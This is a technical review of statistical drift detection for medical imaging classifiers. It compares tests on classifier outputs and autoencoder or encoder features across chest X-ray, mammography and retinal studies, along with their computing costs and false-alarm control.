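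The extra calibration takes computation. In the comparisons in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026), the aggregated test used two sets of 1,999 resamples and 50 steps to adjust the thresholds, while the soft maximum used one set of 1,999 shuffles. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) avoids resampling by using a modified MMD statistic whose distribution is known for large samples. It finds that combining several kernels can still improve power significantly.

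Even with better calibration, parallel testing cannot detect a shift that changes only the relation between outputs and features, as in the portable X-ray example. The monitor could add a third test that uses the product kernel and run each test at a significance level of 0.0167. This would lower power from 0.72 to 0.67 if only the output has shifted and the three tests are independent.

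## Does joining autoencoder features to outputs help on hospital chest X-rays?

Joining autoencoder features to classifier outputs has given at most a small gain over the outputs alone on hospital chest X-rays. The main evidence comes from Kore and colleagues, who tested outputs, autoencoder features and both together on images from Trillium Health Partners. The combination was usually more sensitive than the features alone, but the outputs alone were nearly as sensitive as the combination.

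### Three detectors with the same test

The researchers started with 527,887 X-rays and kept frontal images with complete records, at most one per examination, from the ten most common imaging devices. This left 239,235 X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between 2016 and 2020. Software extracted labels for 14 findings from the radiologists' reports.

All three detectors used MMD with a permutation test and a threshold of 0.05. The output detector used the classifier's 14 probabilities, the autoencoder detector used the 512 averaged features, and the combined detector used all 526 numbers. Because the test was the same for all three, differences between the detectors must come from the vectors and not from a choice between KS tests and MMD.

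Before joining the two vectors, the researchers normalised them independently, but their methods section doesn't specify how. The choice could change the result completely. If they standardised each number separately, the outputs would supply only 2.7% of the expected squared distance between two X-rays. If they scaled each whole vector to length 1, the squared distance between two vectors at an angle $\theta$ would be

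$$2-2\cos\theta.$$

Suppose that $\cos\theta$ averaged 0.95 for the feature vectors of two different patients and 0.80 for their output vectors. The features would then contribute 0.1 and the outputs 0.4, so the outputs would supply 80% of the distance.

The combined test was usually more sensitive than the autoencoder test, which suggests that the outputs had more than 2.7% of the weight. If they had only 2.7%, the two tests should behave much alike unless the outputs shifted far more than the features. Kore and colleagues have published their code, but the X-rays are private, so other hospitals can repeat the procedure only on their own images.

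### Simulated changes in the patients

For most of the experiments, the researchers drew a reference sample of 4,000 X-rays that represented the hospital's patients as a whole. They drew a target sample of the same size in the same way, except that they took between 5% and 50% of it only from one group of patients. They defined the groups by sex, age, hospital site, admission to intensive care, or whether the patient was an inpatient or an outpatient. They repeated each comparison ten times with new samples and plotted the average p-value. In a parallel experiment, they changed the frequency of individual findings instead.

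A "30% increase" in a group therefore doesn't mean that the group's share rises by 30 percentage points. If the group normally makes up a share $s$ of patients and the extra X-rays make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the target sample, the new share is

$$(1-\varepsilon)s+\varepsilon=s+\varepsilon(1-s).$$

The increase that the combined detector needed varied greatly between groups. The last column of this table applies the formula, assuming that the reference sample matched the overall population:

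| Group added | Usual share of patients | Increase detected | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–35 | 6% | 5% | 11% |
| Inpatients | 57% | 30% | 70% |
| Aged 65 or over | 62% | 30% | 73% |

The detectors responded more readily to inpatients, the largest class of patient, than to outpatients, who make up 19%. This contradicted Kore and colleagues' initial suspicion that rare groups are easier to detect, and they did not explain the pattern.

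The definition of MMD accounts for part of it. The X-rays that the researchers drew in the usual way have the same distribution in both samples, so they cancel out. For a fixed kernel, what remains is

$$\mathrm{MMD}(\text{target},\text{reference})=\varepsilon(1-s)\,\mathrm{MMD}(\text{group},\text{everyone else}).$$

The factor $\varepsilon(1-s)$ is the rise in the group's share, and the last term measures how distinctive the group's X-rays are. At the same $\varepsilon$, rarity helps detection, because adding outpatients raises their share by $0.81\varepsilon$, while adding inpatients raises theirs by only $0.43\varepsilon$. For inpatients to be easier to detect despite this, their X-rays must differ from everyone else's nearly twice as much as outpatients' do. Portable machines and visible tubes might explain such a difference.

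By the same formula, a 5% increase in young patients raises their share by 4.7 percentage points, and a 30% increase in older patients raises theirs by 11.4. The second increase is six times the first but changes the population only 2.4 times as much. The remaining difference suggests that the chests of patients aged 18 to 35 differ more from the rest than those of patients over 65 do.

The combined detector was also more sensitive to an increase in men than to an increase in women, which the researchers describe as a hint of inequity. But with only two groups, the distance between them is the same in both directions, so a difference in sensitivity would come mainly from unequal shares of men and women in the reference sample, or from chance across the ten repeats. A real difference in sensitivity is more plausible for the age groups.

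### How many X-rays the combination needs

The researchers ran the combined detector on samples of different sizes while increasing the share of men. With 4,000 images in each sample, the p-value dropped below 0.05 when the share of men had risen by 40% (for example, from 50% to 70% of patients). With 500 images, the p-value never dropped below 0.1.

A rough calculation shows why 500 images were too few. Chance variation in squared MMD is inversely proportional to the sample size, so the smallest detectable MMD is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. With 500 images instead of 4,000, a shift must therefore be about $\sqrt8=2.8$ times as large to be detected. If the smallest detectable increase is 40% with 4,000 images, it would be 113% with 500, which is impossible. Even a target sample made up entirely of men might not bring the average p-value below 0.05.

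Trillium's dataset contains about 4,000 suitable X-rays per month, so the three sites need about a month to collect a target sample of that size. Kore and colleagues note that smaller providers might need several months, so an alarm may come too late for clinicians to act promptly.

The sample-size experiment did not include the detector that uses outputs alone. Including it would have been especially useful with 500 images, because adding hundreds of features to 14 outputs can dilute a change in the outputs, and tests on small samples already have little power to detect one. If the outputs alone had needed 2,000 images where the combination needed 4,000, the extra features would have doubled the wait for an alarm.

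### The first wave of COVID-19

The researchers used the pandemic as a natural shift. They compared 500 X-rays from each of two 30-day windows, moving both windows forward after each test. The combined detector raised alarms for the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay.

The window design explains some of the delay. In the first days of the pandemic, most X-rays in the newer window were still from before the pandemic. The researchers also lengthened the windows when few patients were coming in, until each held 500 images.

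The end of the wave counted as drift because the reference window moved over time. A few months into the pandemic, the older window also contained pandemic X-rays, so a return to ordinary patients looked like a change. This kind of monitor detects recent changes, but it can stop signaling drift while the data are still very different from the data the hospital used to validate its classifier.

The main figure gives p-values only for the combined detector, so the experiment shows that a combination can detect a pandemic, but not that it does so sooner or more reliably than the outputs alone. The pandemic shift was also large. When the researchers added men, the same detector's p-value had not fallen below 0.1 with the same 500 images.

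Merkow and colleagues tracked the signals separately at Massachusetts General Hospital, using 90,581 chest X-ray examinations from July 2019 to June 2021. They measured how far the classifier's outputs, the image features and the metadata (recorded details such as the patient's position) had moved from a fixed reference period in late 2019. All three distances rose together in mid-March 2020 and stayed high. The image features did not obviously shift before the outputs, but they came from MedImageInsight, a pretrained medical image network, and not from an autoencoder.

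According to the metadata, portable machines took 28% of the images in the reference period and 51% from January 2020 onwards. A shift this large is a poor test of whether a second signal adds anything, because either signal can detect it alone.

### Why the average AUROC stayed flat

At Trillium, the classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, barely changed during the first wave. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a patient with a finding higher than a patient without it. The average also stayed fairly stable in most of the simulated shifts. Other measures of predictive performance (F1 score, precision, recall and Brier score) were less sensitive to the simulated shifts than the drift detectors were.

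An average score can stay nearly flat while predictions improve for some findings and worsen for others. When the researchers added patients from one hospital site, the aggregate scores changed by less than 3%, but the F1 scores of individual findings were more likely to reveal the shift. At Massachusetts General, AUROC fell sharply for an enlarged heart and improved for lung opacity.

AUROC also depends only on how the classifier ranks patients, so it stays the same if every predicted probability rises but the ranking does not change.

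The labels are also a weakness, because the software that produced them had no separate category for COVID-19. The AUROC therefore measured how well the classifier identified findings such as pneumonia, rather than COVID-19 itself. If the wording of radiologists' reports changed during the pandemic, the labels could also have become less accurate in the period when the researchers needed them to judge the classifier.

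### Average p-values and missing controls

The comparison between the three detectors relies on curves of average p-values, which are a poor substitute for detection rates. If a detector gives a p-value of 0.001 in nine repeats and 0.60 in the tenth, the average is 0.061. The curve then stays above the threshold, although the detector raised an alarm in 90% of the repeats.

In a simple model of a one-sided test with a normally distributed statistic, an average p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 75%, and an average of 0.10 to about 57%. If the sample-size curve also shows averages, some samples of 500 images may have produced an alarm even though the p-value "never drops below 0.1".

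Kore and colleagues also report no statistical test of the difference between detectors. Their ten repeats are too few to measure a small difference, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues resampled each shift 200 times and reported the fraction that their detectors caught. With ten repeats, a detector with a true sensitivity of 75% could easily raise between five and ten alarms. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 80% from 75% would take about 1,100 independent repeats for each detector, though fewer if both ran on the same samples. "Nearly as sensitive" could therefore mean that the features add a little, add nothing, or do slight harm.

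The main results also lack a control without a shift, because the smallest simulated increase was 5%. Without that control, a detector that raises too many false alarms will look more sensitive than it is. Badea and colleagues checked for this by comparing clean samples with each other, but the Trillium comparison includes no such check for any of its three detectors.

Repeated X-rays of the same patient are one possible source of false alarms. The dataset has about three images per patient. The researchers kept each patient from appearing in both the reference and target samples, but the methods section describes the samples sometimes as images and sometimes as patients, so it is unclear whether one patient could contribute several X-rays to the same sample. If so, shuffling individual images could inflate the false alarm rate. The effect might be larger for the autoencoder features than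 for the outputs, because the features reflect body size and other traits that make one patient's X-rays resemble each other.

The output detector may also have been weaker than necessary. In the *Failing Loudly* experiments, KS tests on a classifier's outputs detected more shifts than MMD did, and Kore and colleagues did not try KS tests. Using MMD throughout allows a clean comparison of the vectors, but a hospital would want to know whether the combination beats the best test it can run on the outputs. If the combination is only slightly better than MMD on outputs, it could be no better than KS tests on outputs, or even worse.

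### The same kind of test at another hospital

Merkow and colleagues applied the MMD p-value method from the Trillium study to their own data. They report that the p-values were volatile and regularly fell below 0.05 even without a substantial shift. Their 30-day windows moved forward one day at a time, so neighbouring windows shared 29 days of X-rays, and large day-to-day swings in the p-values cannot reflect equally large changes in the patients.

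They call these alarms false, but some may have been statistically correct. The test checks for any difference between two distributions, and with thousands of images it can detect differences too small to matter, such as an ordinary seasonal change in the patients. The result therefore shows that the method could be a nuisance in daily use, but it does not measure the false alarm rate on data that had not shifted.

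The comparison also does not settle whether to join the two signals, because the account of it does not specify whether the vectors contained outputs, image features or both. The researchers were promoting their own alternative, which measures the size of a shift instead of its statistical significance. Several of them work for Microsoft, which has a pending patent application covering parts of that system.

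### Shifts that the Trillium experiment left out

The simulated shifts probably favoured the outputs. Older patients, inpatients and patients in intensive care have different diseases from other patients, so adding them changes how often the findings occur, which should change the outputs of a classifier trained to recognise those findings. When Kore and colleagues added a group, they listed the other characteristics whose share rose by more than 5%. A change described as a shift in age could therefore be partly a shift in disease.

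Autoencoder features are more likely to help when the images change but the diseases do not, for example after a hospital replaces its scanners. The Trillium experiments did not simulate a change of scanner, and the researchers had removed the X-rays that did not come from the ten most common devices, which were about 2% of all X-rays. They also could not test shifts in race or ethnicity because the hospital system does not record either.

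## Does testing outputs and features separately detect more?

In the main study of parallel testing, Roschewitz and colleagues detected far more shifts by testing outputs and features separately than by testing outputs alone. Unlike the Trillium experiments, theirs included scanner changes. Nearly all their features came from encoders that do not reconstruct images, so the results are only indirect evidence about autoencoders.

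### The images and the tests

The researchers used public collections of three kinds of image, with a separate classifier for each:

- PadChest contains chest X-rays from Spain, taken with two scanners. The classifier looks for pneumonia.
- EMBED contains mammograms from the United States, taken with six scanners. The classifier sorts breasts into four classes of density.
- RETINA combines three datasets of photographs of the back of the eye, from the United States, India and France. The devices range from high-quality scanners to phones. The classifier looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes.

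*Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the study, adds a second chest X-ray dataset, RSNA Pneumonia Detection.

The researchers simulated each shift by changing which images went into the target sample. In PadChest, for example, they raised the share of patients with pneumonia from 4% to 20%, or lowered the share of women from 51% to 25%. The images were real and unaltered, so a scanner shift reflected actual differences between machines, not computer-generated blur. For each shift, they drew 200 target samples and counted how many triggered an alarm.

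Their combined detector, Duo, runs a KS test on the predicted probability of each class and one MMD permutation test on 32 principal components of an encoder's features. It then applies a Bonferroni correction to all the p-values. The four density classes give five p-values and a threshold of 0.01, while a two-class task gives three and a threshold of 0.0167.

The correction is slightly stricter than necessary with two classes. The two probabilities add up to 1, so their KS tests always give the same p-value, and the correction counts it twice. Even so, in the normal model used earlier, the feature test's power would fall from 0.80 to only 0.66, compared with 0.45 alongside 14 outputs.

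### What each test detected

In a reply to a reviewer, Roschewitz and colleagues reported the detection rates for PadChest with 1,000 new X-rays. The features came from a self-supervised encoder trained on ordinary photographs.

| Change in the X-rays | Outputs, KS tests | Features, MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia rises from 4% to 20% | 100% | 65% |
| Women fall from 51% to 25% | 5% | 100% |
| Scans from one of the two scanners fall from 42% to 25% | 75% | 100% |
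| Average | 60% | 88% |

Duo's average was close to 100%, so it must have detected nearly every instance of all three shifts.

A 5% detection rate is what a test with a 5% false alarm rate gives when nothing has changed, so the outputs contained almost no usable evidence about sex. A rough calculation shows why. With 2,000 reference X-rays and 1,000 new ones, the KS tests on a two-class output need a gap of about 0.057 between the cumulative distributions. When the share of women falls by 26 percentage points, the gap is

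$$0.26\times\lvert F_{\text{men}}-F_{\text{women}}\rvert .$$

The pneumonia scores of men and women would therefore have to differ by about 0.22 at some point on the scale. A pneumonia classifier would probably not score them so differently. By the same calculation, detecting the rise in pneumonia requires a difference of 0.36 between sick and healthy patients, which a reasonably accurate classifier should produce.

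In this example, Duo's stricter threshold raises the gap needed for detection only from 0.057 to 0.060, so adding the feature test can leave the output test almost as sensitive as before.

The mammograms gave a similar result. One scanner shift reduced the most common scanner's share from 79% to 55%. With 250 examinations, testing the outputs detected 25% of scanner shifts, while every feature test except the one with a randomly weighted encoder detected at least 80%. Testing the outputs again worked better for prevalence shifts. Even with 1,000 images, feature tests detected fewer than half of these shifts, averaged over the datasets. At that sample size, Duo detected more than 80% of nearly every kind of shift.

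One reviewer objected to the claim that Duo "performs best overall", because a single test beat it in several cases. The researchers replied that they meant the highest average across shifts. That average depends on which shifts a study includes. On the PadChest figures, outputs alone would beat features alone if more than 63% of shifts were changes in prevalence and the rest were split equally between sex and scanner. With 1,000 images, Duo does well whatever the mixture. With smaller samples, a hospital that cared only about prevalence would do better with outputs alone.

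With 200 repetitions, a rate of 80% has a sampling error of about 5 or 6 percentage points either way. But all the samples for a given shift come from the same collection and the same classifier, so this error does not include the variation between hospitals or between classifiers.

### False alarms

When the target samples had no shift, most detectors raised alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. The exception was the output-based test on mammograms, which gave somewhat more false alarms and so increased Duo's rate too.

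Roschewitz and colleagues attribute the excess to the very uneven density classes. A small random sample can contain a noticeably different mixture of predictions even when nothing has shifted. This is probably not the whole explanation, because a KS test already allows for chance differences between independent samples.

The sampling may also have contributed. The reference images came from one fixed pool and the target images from another. If the pools happened to differ slightly in their mix of densities, every target sample would have that difference, and the outputs would be the signal most likely to show it. The four images in each examination could also cause false alarms if they were treated as independent in the KS tests.

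The excess false alarms slightly inflate the outputs' 25% detection rate on mammograms. The feature tests' false alarm rate stayed near 5%, so their advantage on scanner shifts is real.

### The choice of encoder

The researchers ran the same MMD test with features from several encoders:

| Encoder | Training | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Under 80% on mammography scanner shifts with 250 examinations |
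| Supervised | Classifying ordinary photographs | Missed a milder sex shift in RSNA |
| Task model | The medical task itself | Missed the same sex shift |
| Self-supervised, ordinary images | Matching altered copies of photographs | Among the best, especially for subtle shifts |
| Self-supervised, medical images | Matching altered copies of the same kind of medical image | Similar, sometimes slightly worse |
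| RetFound, retinal images only | Reconstructing hidden parts of an image | Level with the other self-supervised encoders |

Both supervised encoders missed one sex shift, a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25%, even with large target samples. The two self-supervised encoders detected an average of 85% of all the sex shifts with 250 images and 100% with 1,000. Because only the encoder changed, this is good evidence that its training can determine whether a feature test works.

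The researchers explain that a pneumonia classifier mainly captures signs of pneumonia, while a self-supervised encoder also captures characteristics such as sex and scanner. This explanation fits the task model's results but not the whole pattern, since an encoder trained to classify ordinary photographs wasn't trained to detect pneumonia either. Models trained to classify images may discard such characteristics whatever the categories are.

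More surprisingly, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs sometimes beat one trained on medical images. Roschewitz and colleagues do not establish why. It may be because telling varied photographs apart requires a wider range of visual features than telling mammograms apart.

A reviewer asked how a hospital could know whether an encoder had recorded a characteristic nobody had thought to check. The reply was that self-supervised encoders beat supervised ones in every scenario, but this result does not show that they record every characteristic.

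RetFound is the only autoencoder in the comparison, and it is a masked autoencoder rather than the ordinary kind used at Trillium. It performed as well as the contrastive encoders, which suggests that learning by reconstruction can produce useful features for drift detection.

However, the retinal images were an easy test. They came from three countries and very different cameras, and the full procedure identified the resulting shifts perfectly with 250 images. When several encoders detect almost every shift, their results can't be used to rank them. The researchers did not test RetFound on the sex shifts on which the other encoders performed differently, or an ordinary autoencoder on any shift.

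### Using disagreement to identify the type of shift

A monitor that runs separate tests knows which of them raised an alarm, and this gives a clue to the cause. The clue is not sufficient, because a new scanner can change the outputs and an outbreak can change the features. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore remove the estimated effect of prevalence and run the tests again:

1. Run Duo. If it raises no alarm, stop.
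2. Use the classifier's outputs to estimate how common each class is in the target sample.
3. Resample the labelled reference images until each class is as common as that estimate.
4. Compare the features of the adjusted reference sample with those of the target sample. If they no longer differ significantly, attribute the shift to prevalence alone.
5. If the features still differ, conclude that there is a covariate shift. Then compare the outputs before and after the adjustment to find out whether prevalence has changed too.

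The final decision depends on three comparisons:

| Features after adjustment | Outputs before adjustment | Outputs after adjustment | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Either | Either | Prevalence shift only |
| Differ | Differ | Match | Both kinds of shift |
| Differ | Differ | Differ | Covariate shift only |
| Differ | Match | Either | Covariate shift only |

Suppose the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 4% to 20% and nothing else changes. Both tests may raise an alarm at first, because X-rays of sick patients look different from those of healthy ones. After the monitor resamples the reference set to contain 20% pneumonia, the features should match, and the monitor correctly reports a prevalence shift. If the hospital had also changed its scanners, the features would still differ after resampling.

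The adjustment needs enough labelled examples of the rarer class. A reference set of 2,000 X-rays with 4% pneumonia has only 80 pneumonia images. To raise that share to 20%, the monitor must either discard most of the healthy images, which leaves 400 images in total, or use each pneumonia image several times.

The type of shift matters because the wrong correction can make a model worse. Roschewitz and colleagues applied a standard correction for prevalence shift to a pneumonia classifier's probabilities. When prevalence rose from 3% to 20%, the correction made the probabilities match the true frequency of disease again. When they instead raised one scanner's share from 40% to 90%, the correction made the probabilities much less accurate.

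### How accurate is the identification?

The figures below, from the longer version of the study, show the average share of samples for which the procedure gave the right answer. A shift that Duo missed counted as an error.

| Simulated shift | Images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or site | 500 | 89% |
| Sex and prevalence, RSNA | 1,000 | 97% |
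| Sex and prevalence, PadChest | 1,000 | 75% |
| Scanner and prevalence, PadChest | 1,000 | 77% |
| Scanner and prevalence, mammograms | 1,000 | 79% |
| Site and prevalence, retinal images | 1,000 | 100% |

With 500 images, the procedure also identified more than 90% of pure sex shifts correctly at all but one shift size. The conference version, which uses fewer datasets, reports averages of 91% for prevalence, 87% for covariate and 75% for mixed shifts with 500 images.

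The rule can correctly identify at most about 95% of prevalence shifts. Even after a perfect adjustment, a feature test at level 0.05 finds a difference 5% of the time by chance, and the procedure then reports a covariate shift.

Sex shifts are easy to identify because they change the features but barely affect the outputs, so the rule does not indicate a change in prevalence.

A covariate shift that changes the outputs is harder to identify. In the earlier example, a new scanner raised the share of patients flagged from 17% to 26%, from which the monitor would incorrectly estimate a prevalence of 23%. In a reference sample adjusted to that prevalence, 26% of patients would also be flagged. If the monitor compared only these shares, it would find no difference in outputs and wrongly report a mixed shift.

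The KS tests provide some protection because they compare whole distributions of probabilities. An outbreak adds patients with high scores, while a new scanner might move many healthy patients from low scores to middle ones. If the scanner did that, no mixture of the old scores for sick and healthy patients would reproduce the new distribution.

The same property can cause errors when both kinds of shift are present. If the new scanner changes the shape of the output distribution, the outputs will still differ after the adjustment, and the rule will report only a covariate shift. A mixed shift is easiest to recognise when the change in prevalence affects the outputs but the scanner barely does.

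The conclusion that only prevalence has changed needs the most caution. It relies on the feature test finding no difference, and a test on a small sample can easily miss one. A hospital that acted on this conclusion might apply the correction that made the probabilities worse in the demonstration.

The procedure also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a change in the patients' sex ratio, since both are covariate shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding recorded details such as age and sex. The procedure has no category for concept shift or for a new disease.

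### Why was the gain so small at Trillium?

The Trillium study by Kore and colleagues joined the two signals into one vector and found at most a small gain over outputs alone. The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Kore and colleagues | Roschewitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs | 14 findings | 2 or 4 classes |
| Test on outputs | MMD | KS |
| Encoder | Autoencoder, 512 numbers | Mostly contrastive, 32 components |
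| Combination | One MMD test on 526 numbers | Separate tests |
| Shifts | Sex, age, site, type of patient, findings | Prevalence, sex, scanner or site |
| New images per test | Usually 4,000 | 100 to 1,000 |

Neither study varied these differences one at a time. Roschewitz and colleagues did change the encoder while keeping the test fixed, but they didn't include an autoencoder like the one at Trillium.

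Much of the contrast is probably due to the kind of shift tested. The Trillium shifts were better suited to detection from outputs and did not include the scanner changes that features detected so well on mammograms.

However, both studies simulated changes in the proportion of men and women. If half of Trillium's patients are men, the largest simulated increase took their share to 75%, almost the same change as in PadChest. In the Trillium study, the joined vector's p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 X-rays in each sample. In PadChest, self-supervised features detected 85% of sex shifts with 250 new images. PadChest's larger reference sample does not explain the difference, because comparing 250 images with 2,000 is slightly less precise than comparing 500 with 500. The gap may be smaller than it looks if the Trillium p-values are averages.

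One plausible reason is the encoder, which determined whether the test detected the RSNA sex shift. Another is the number of dimensions. If the dimensions were independent and reducing their number preserved the shift, a test on 526 dimensions would need about four times as many images as a test on 32. But the reduction can also remove the shift. Merkow and colleagues went from 128 dimensions to 1,024 when they replaced their variational autoencoder.

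For the other shifts, how much features add may depend on the number of outputs. A pneumonia classifier gives only one independent number. A classifier that outputs 14 findings leaves less for features to add, because it can reflect an older population through enlarged hearts, or patients from an intensive care unit through fluid around the lungs. But extra outputs help only if they vary separately. In the experiments by Badea and colleagues, five outputs varied mostly along a single line, and an MMD test on them missed almost half of the altered images.

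The choice of output test is a less likely explanation. KS tests worked better on outputs in *Failing Loudly*, so they should have left less room for features to help, yet the study that used them found the large gain. Separate tests would probably not have fixed the Trillium combination, because they can add detections only where the feature test works on its own, and the autoencoder test was usually the weaker of the two.

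Researchers could settle part of the question with public materials. The Trillium autoencoder is in a public software library, and PadChest and the code for Duo are also public. Repeating the PadChest experiment with that autoencoder would show whether its features detect the sex and scanner shifts, and joining the same features to the outputs would isolate the effect of concatenation. Because the autoencoder's training data included PadChest, failure to detect the shifts would be more informative than success.

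## What does the added signal cost in a running monitor?

Adding autoencoder features to an output-based monitor takes little computing power at the scale of a hospital. The larger burdens are keeping a second network and its reference sample consistent for years, and paying people to investigate more alarms.

### Computing and storage

Badea and colleagues measured what several signals need for one window of 200 chest X-rays:

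| Signal | Time | Stored data | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the logits | 0.019 ms | 0.08 KiB | 8 KiB |
| MMD on the logits | 0.97 ms | 13 KiB | 208 KiB |
| MMD on 64 components of the features | 2.2 ms | 651 KiB | 300 KiB |

Most of the 651 KiB is the matrix that turns 1,024 features into 64 principal components. Even if the monitor repeated the whole feature calculation for each of 999 shuffles, the test would take about two seconds.

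However, these timings exclude decoding the images and running the neural network. The features came from an internal layer of the classifier, so there was no second network to run. An autoencoder has to process every image, which takes far more computation than the test. Reducing one image's features to 64 components takes about 65,000 multiplications, while processing one X-ray with DenseNet-121, the classifier in the study, takes nearly 3 billion. Adding an encoder of similar size would roughly double the computation per image.

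Most hospitals can still handle that computation. Merkow and colleagues used Massachusetts General data with about 143 test images a day, a light load for one graphics processor. A service with millions of inputs a day could encode a random sample, because the tests need only hundreds or thousands of inputs.

Computing MMD exactly can take too much memory because it compares every pair of images. With 4,000 images in each sample, as in most of the Trillium experiments, the full table of similarities has 64 million entries and takes up 512 megabytes. Badea and colleagues avoided this with an approximation whose memory use grows only in proportion to the number of images.

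### Keeping the encoder and the reference sample consistent

Autoencoders that reconstruct images equally well can have different features, so a hospital that retrains its autoencoder can no longer compare new features with the old reference features. It has to encode the reference images again, if it still has them, or collect a new reference sample. Either way, it must also recalculate its alarm thresholds.

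When an autoencoder is trained at each site, its encoder becomes less suitable as the images change, but after retraining, new results can no longer be compared with earlier ones. Merkow and colleagues consider this a basic weakness. A new hospital can skip the training by using their fixed, pretrained encoder, but it still needs its own reference sample and must recalibrate the signal weights.

A fixed encoder can also be an autoencoder. *Drift Detection for Black Box Deep Learning Models* (Piano, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that has bought a model and cannot see its internal features. The paper tests a variational autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion and a separate ResNet-18 classifier. The ResNet-18 was trained on the same collection of photographs as the monitored model in the adversarial test, and on different images in the other tests. In each test,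 20% of 1,000 images came from a changed source. The figures are the probability that a sample with drift lay further from the reference than a sample without drift, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Change | Monitored model's own features | Pretrained autoencoder | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial photographs | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Coloured digits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Documents with a coloured background | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
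| Documents with a background picture | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The autoencoder worked well without any local training, but the best encoder depended on the change, so choosing one still takes testing. None of the images were medical, and the study didn't compare these features with the model's outputs.

Features also depend on how software crops, resizes and scales an image before encoding. An update to any of these steps can shift the features even if the patients and scanners have not changed. The hospital then has to re-encode its reference images with the updated steps and recheck the false alarm rate. Such an update can shift outputs too, but a second network may need its own preprocessing. For example, one of the newer networks that Badea and colleagues tested takes images of 256 by 256 pixels, while their other networks take 224 by 224.

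A feature-based detector needs the images, while an output-based detector needs only the classifier's scores. In the European Union, manufacturers are responsible for monitoring their medical devices after sale. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, note that a manufacturer would need technical access to the images and would have to consider data protection carefully. Running the encoder inside the hospital and sending out only the features would help, but the features may still reveal personal characteristics. In experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues, self-supervised features responded strongly to changes in patients' sex.

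### False alarms add up over time

If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, a monitor that runs one independent test a month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Adding a second independent test each month at the same rate raises the chance to 71%. Running both tests at 2.5% brings it back to 46% but makes each test somewhat less sensitive. If the tests run daily at the 5% level, a hospital should expect about 18 false alarms a year from each detector. These alarms tend to come in runs if the daily windows overlap.

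Factories have long used control charts for this problem. A control chart plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when the measurement leaves its normal range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) recommends them for medical AI because a well-designed chart limits false alarms and raises real ones with little delay.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) applied control charts to image features. They scored each image by the cosine similarity between its features and the average feature vector of the training images, then plotted each day's average score on two charts.

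The *three-sigma chart* raises an alarm when the day's average $x_i$ is more than three standard deviations from the normal mean $\mu$. The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart adds up smaller deviations. For a fall in similarity, it computes

$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+\mu-x_i-k)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_i$ exceeds a threshold $h$. A similar sum detects rises. Common choices are $k=\sigma/2$ and $h=4\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

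If the daily average falls by one standard deviation and stays there, the sum grows by about $\sigma/2$ a day, and the CUSUM chart raises an alarm after eight or nine days on average, compared with about 44 for the three-sigma chart. But if nothing has changed and the daily values are independent and normally distributed, the CUSUM chart gives a false alarm about every 168 days, compared with 370 for the three-sigma chart. A second, independent CUSUM chart for another signal would cut the average time between false alarms to about 84 days.

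Zamzmi and colleagues simulated streams of 100 images a day. On day 31, the share of CT slices taken from the wrong direction rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. The CUSUM chart raised an alarm two days after the change. The three-sigma chart raised one on day 34 but stayed within its limits on most later days. In another stream, the CUSUM chart detected CT scans, bone X-rays and other wrong image types among chest X-rays on the first day. It also detected children's X-rays among adults', but only after several false alarms.

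The three-sigma limits may have been too wide for daily averages. They used the $\sigma$ of individual training images, but the average of 100 independent images has only a tenth of that standard deviation.

The study tested autoencoder features on single images. The features identified only 1.4% of the wrongly oriented CT slices, while features from two other networks identified 98% and 98.5%. This comparison was unfair to the autoencoder, because the other networks had been trained on labels that distinguished the right slices from the wrong ones. In another test, the task was to separate chest X-rays from other images, and the other networks had been trained only on labels for healthy and abnormal X-rays. The autoencoder features identified 91% of the images that weren't chest X-rays, compared with 98% and 93% for features from the other two networks.

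This kind of chart takes few resources to maintain because it needs only the average feature vector, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the reference data. However, reducing the features to one similarity score discards a lot of information, so the chart cannot detect a shift that changes the features but leaves their average angle to the reference vector the same.

### Combining signals into one score

A hospital may prefer one chart to a dozen. *CheXstray* combines three kinds of information about chest X-rays: metadata such as the patient's age and the scanner's manufacturer, variational autoencoder features, and the classifier's predicted probabilities. For each 30-day window, it calculates a score in four steps:

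1. Compare each quantity with the reference sample, using the KS statistic for numbers and a chi-square statistic for categories.
2. Subtract that statistic's usual mean and divide by its usual standard deviation, both taken from windows of validation data.
3. Multiply the result by a weight.
4. Add up the weighted results, with the sign reversed so that a falling score indicates drift.

Each statistic's weight is the strength of its correlation with the classifier's AUROC across a set of labelled windows. The developers added badly classified images to these windows because performance varied too little in the ordinary validation data.

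The developers tested the score on PadChest images from 2014. In the first experiment, they replaced the incoming X-rays with ones that were difficult for the classifier. The weighted score clearly separated three levels of difficulty, while a plain average hardly separated them. This favours the weighting, but the developers had set the weights using images chosen in much the same way. They had also chosen the difficult images by predicted probability, which directly changes one of the score's inputs.

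The second experiment added side-view X-rays to a stream of frontal ones and then removed the frontal ones. The score fell to about −4 and then to −8. The metadata record the direction of each image, so they could have revealed this change without an autoencoder.

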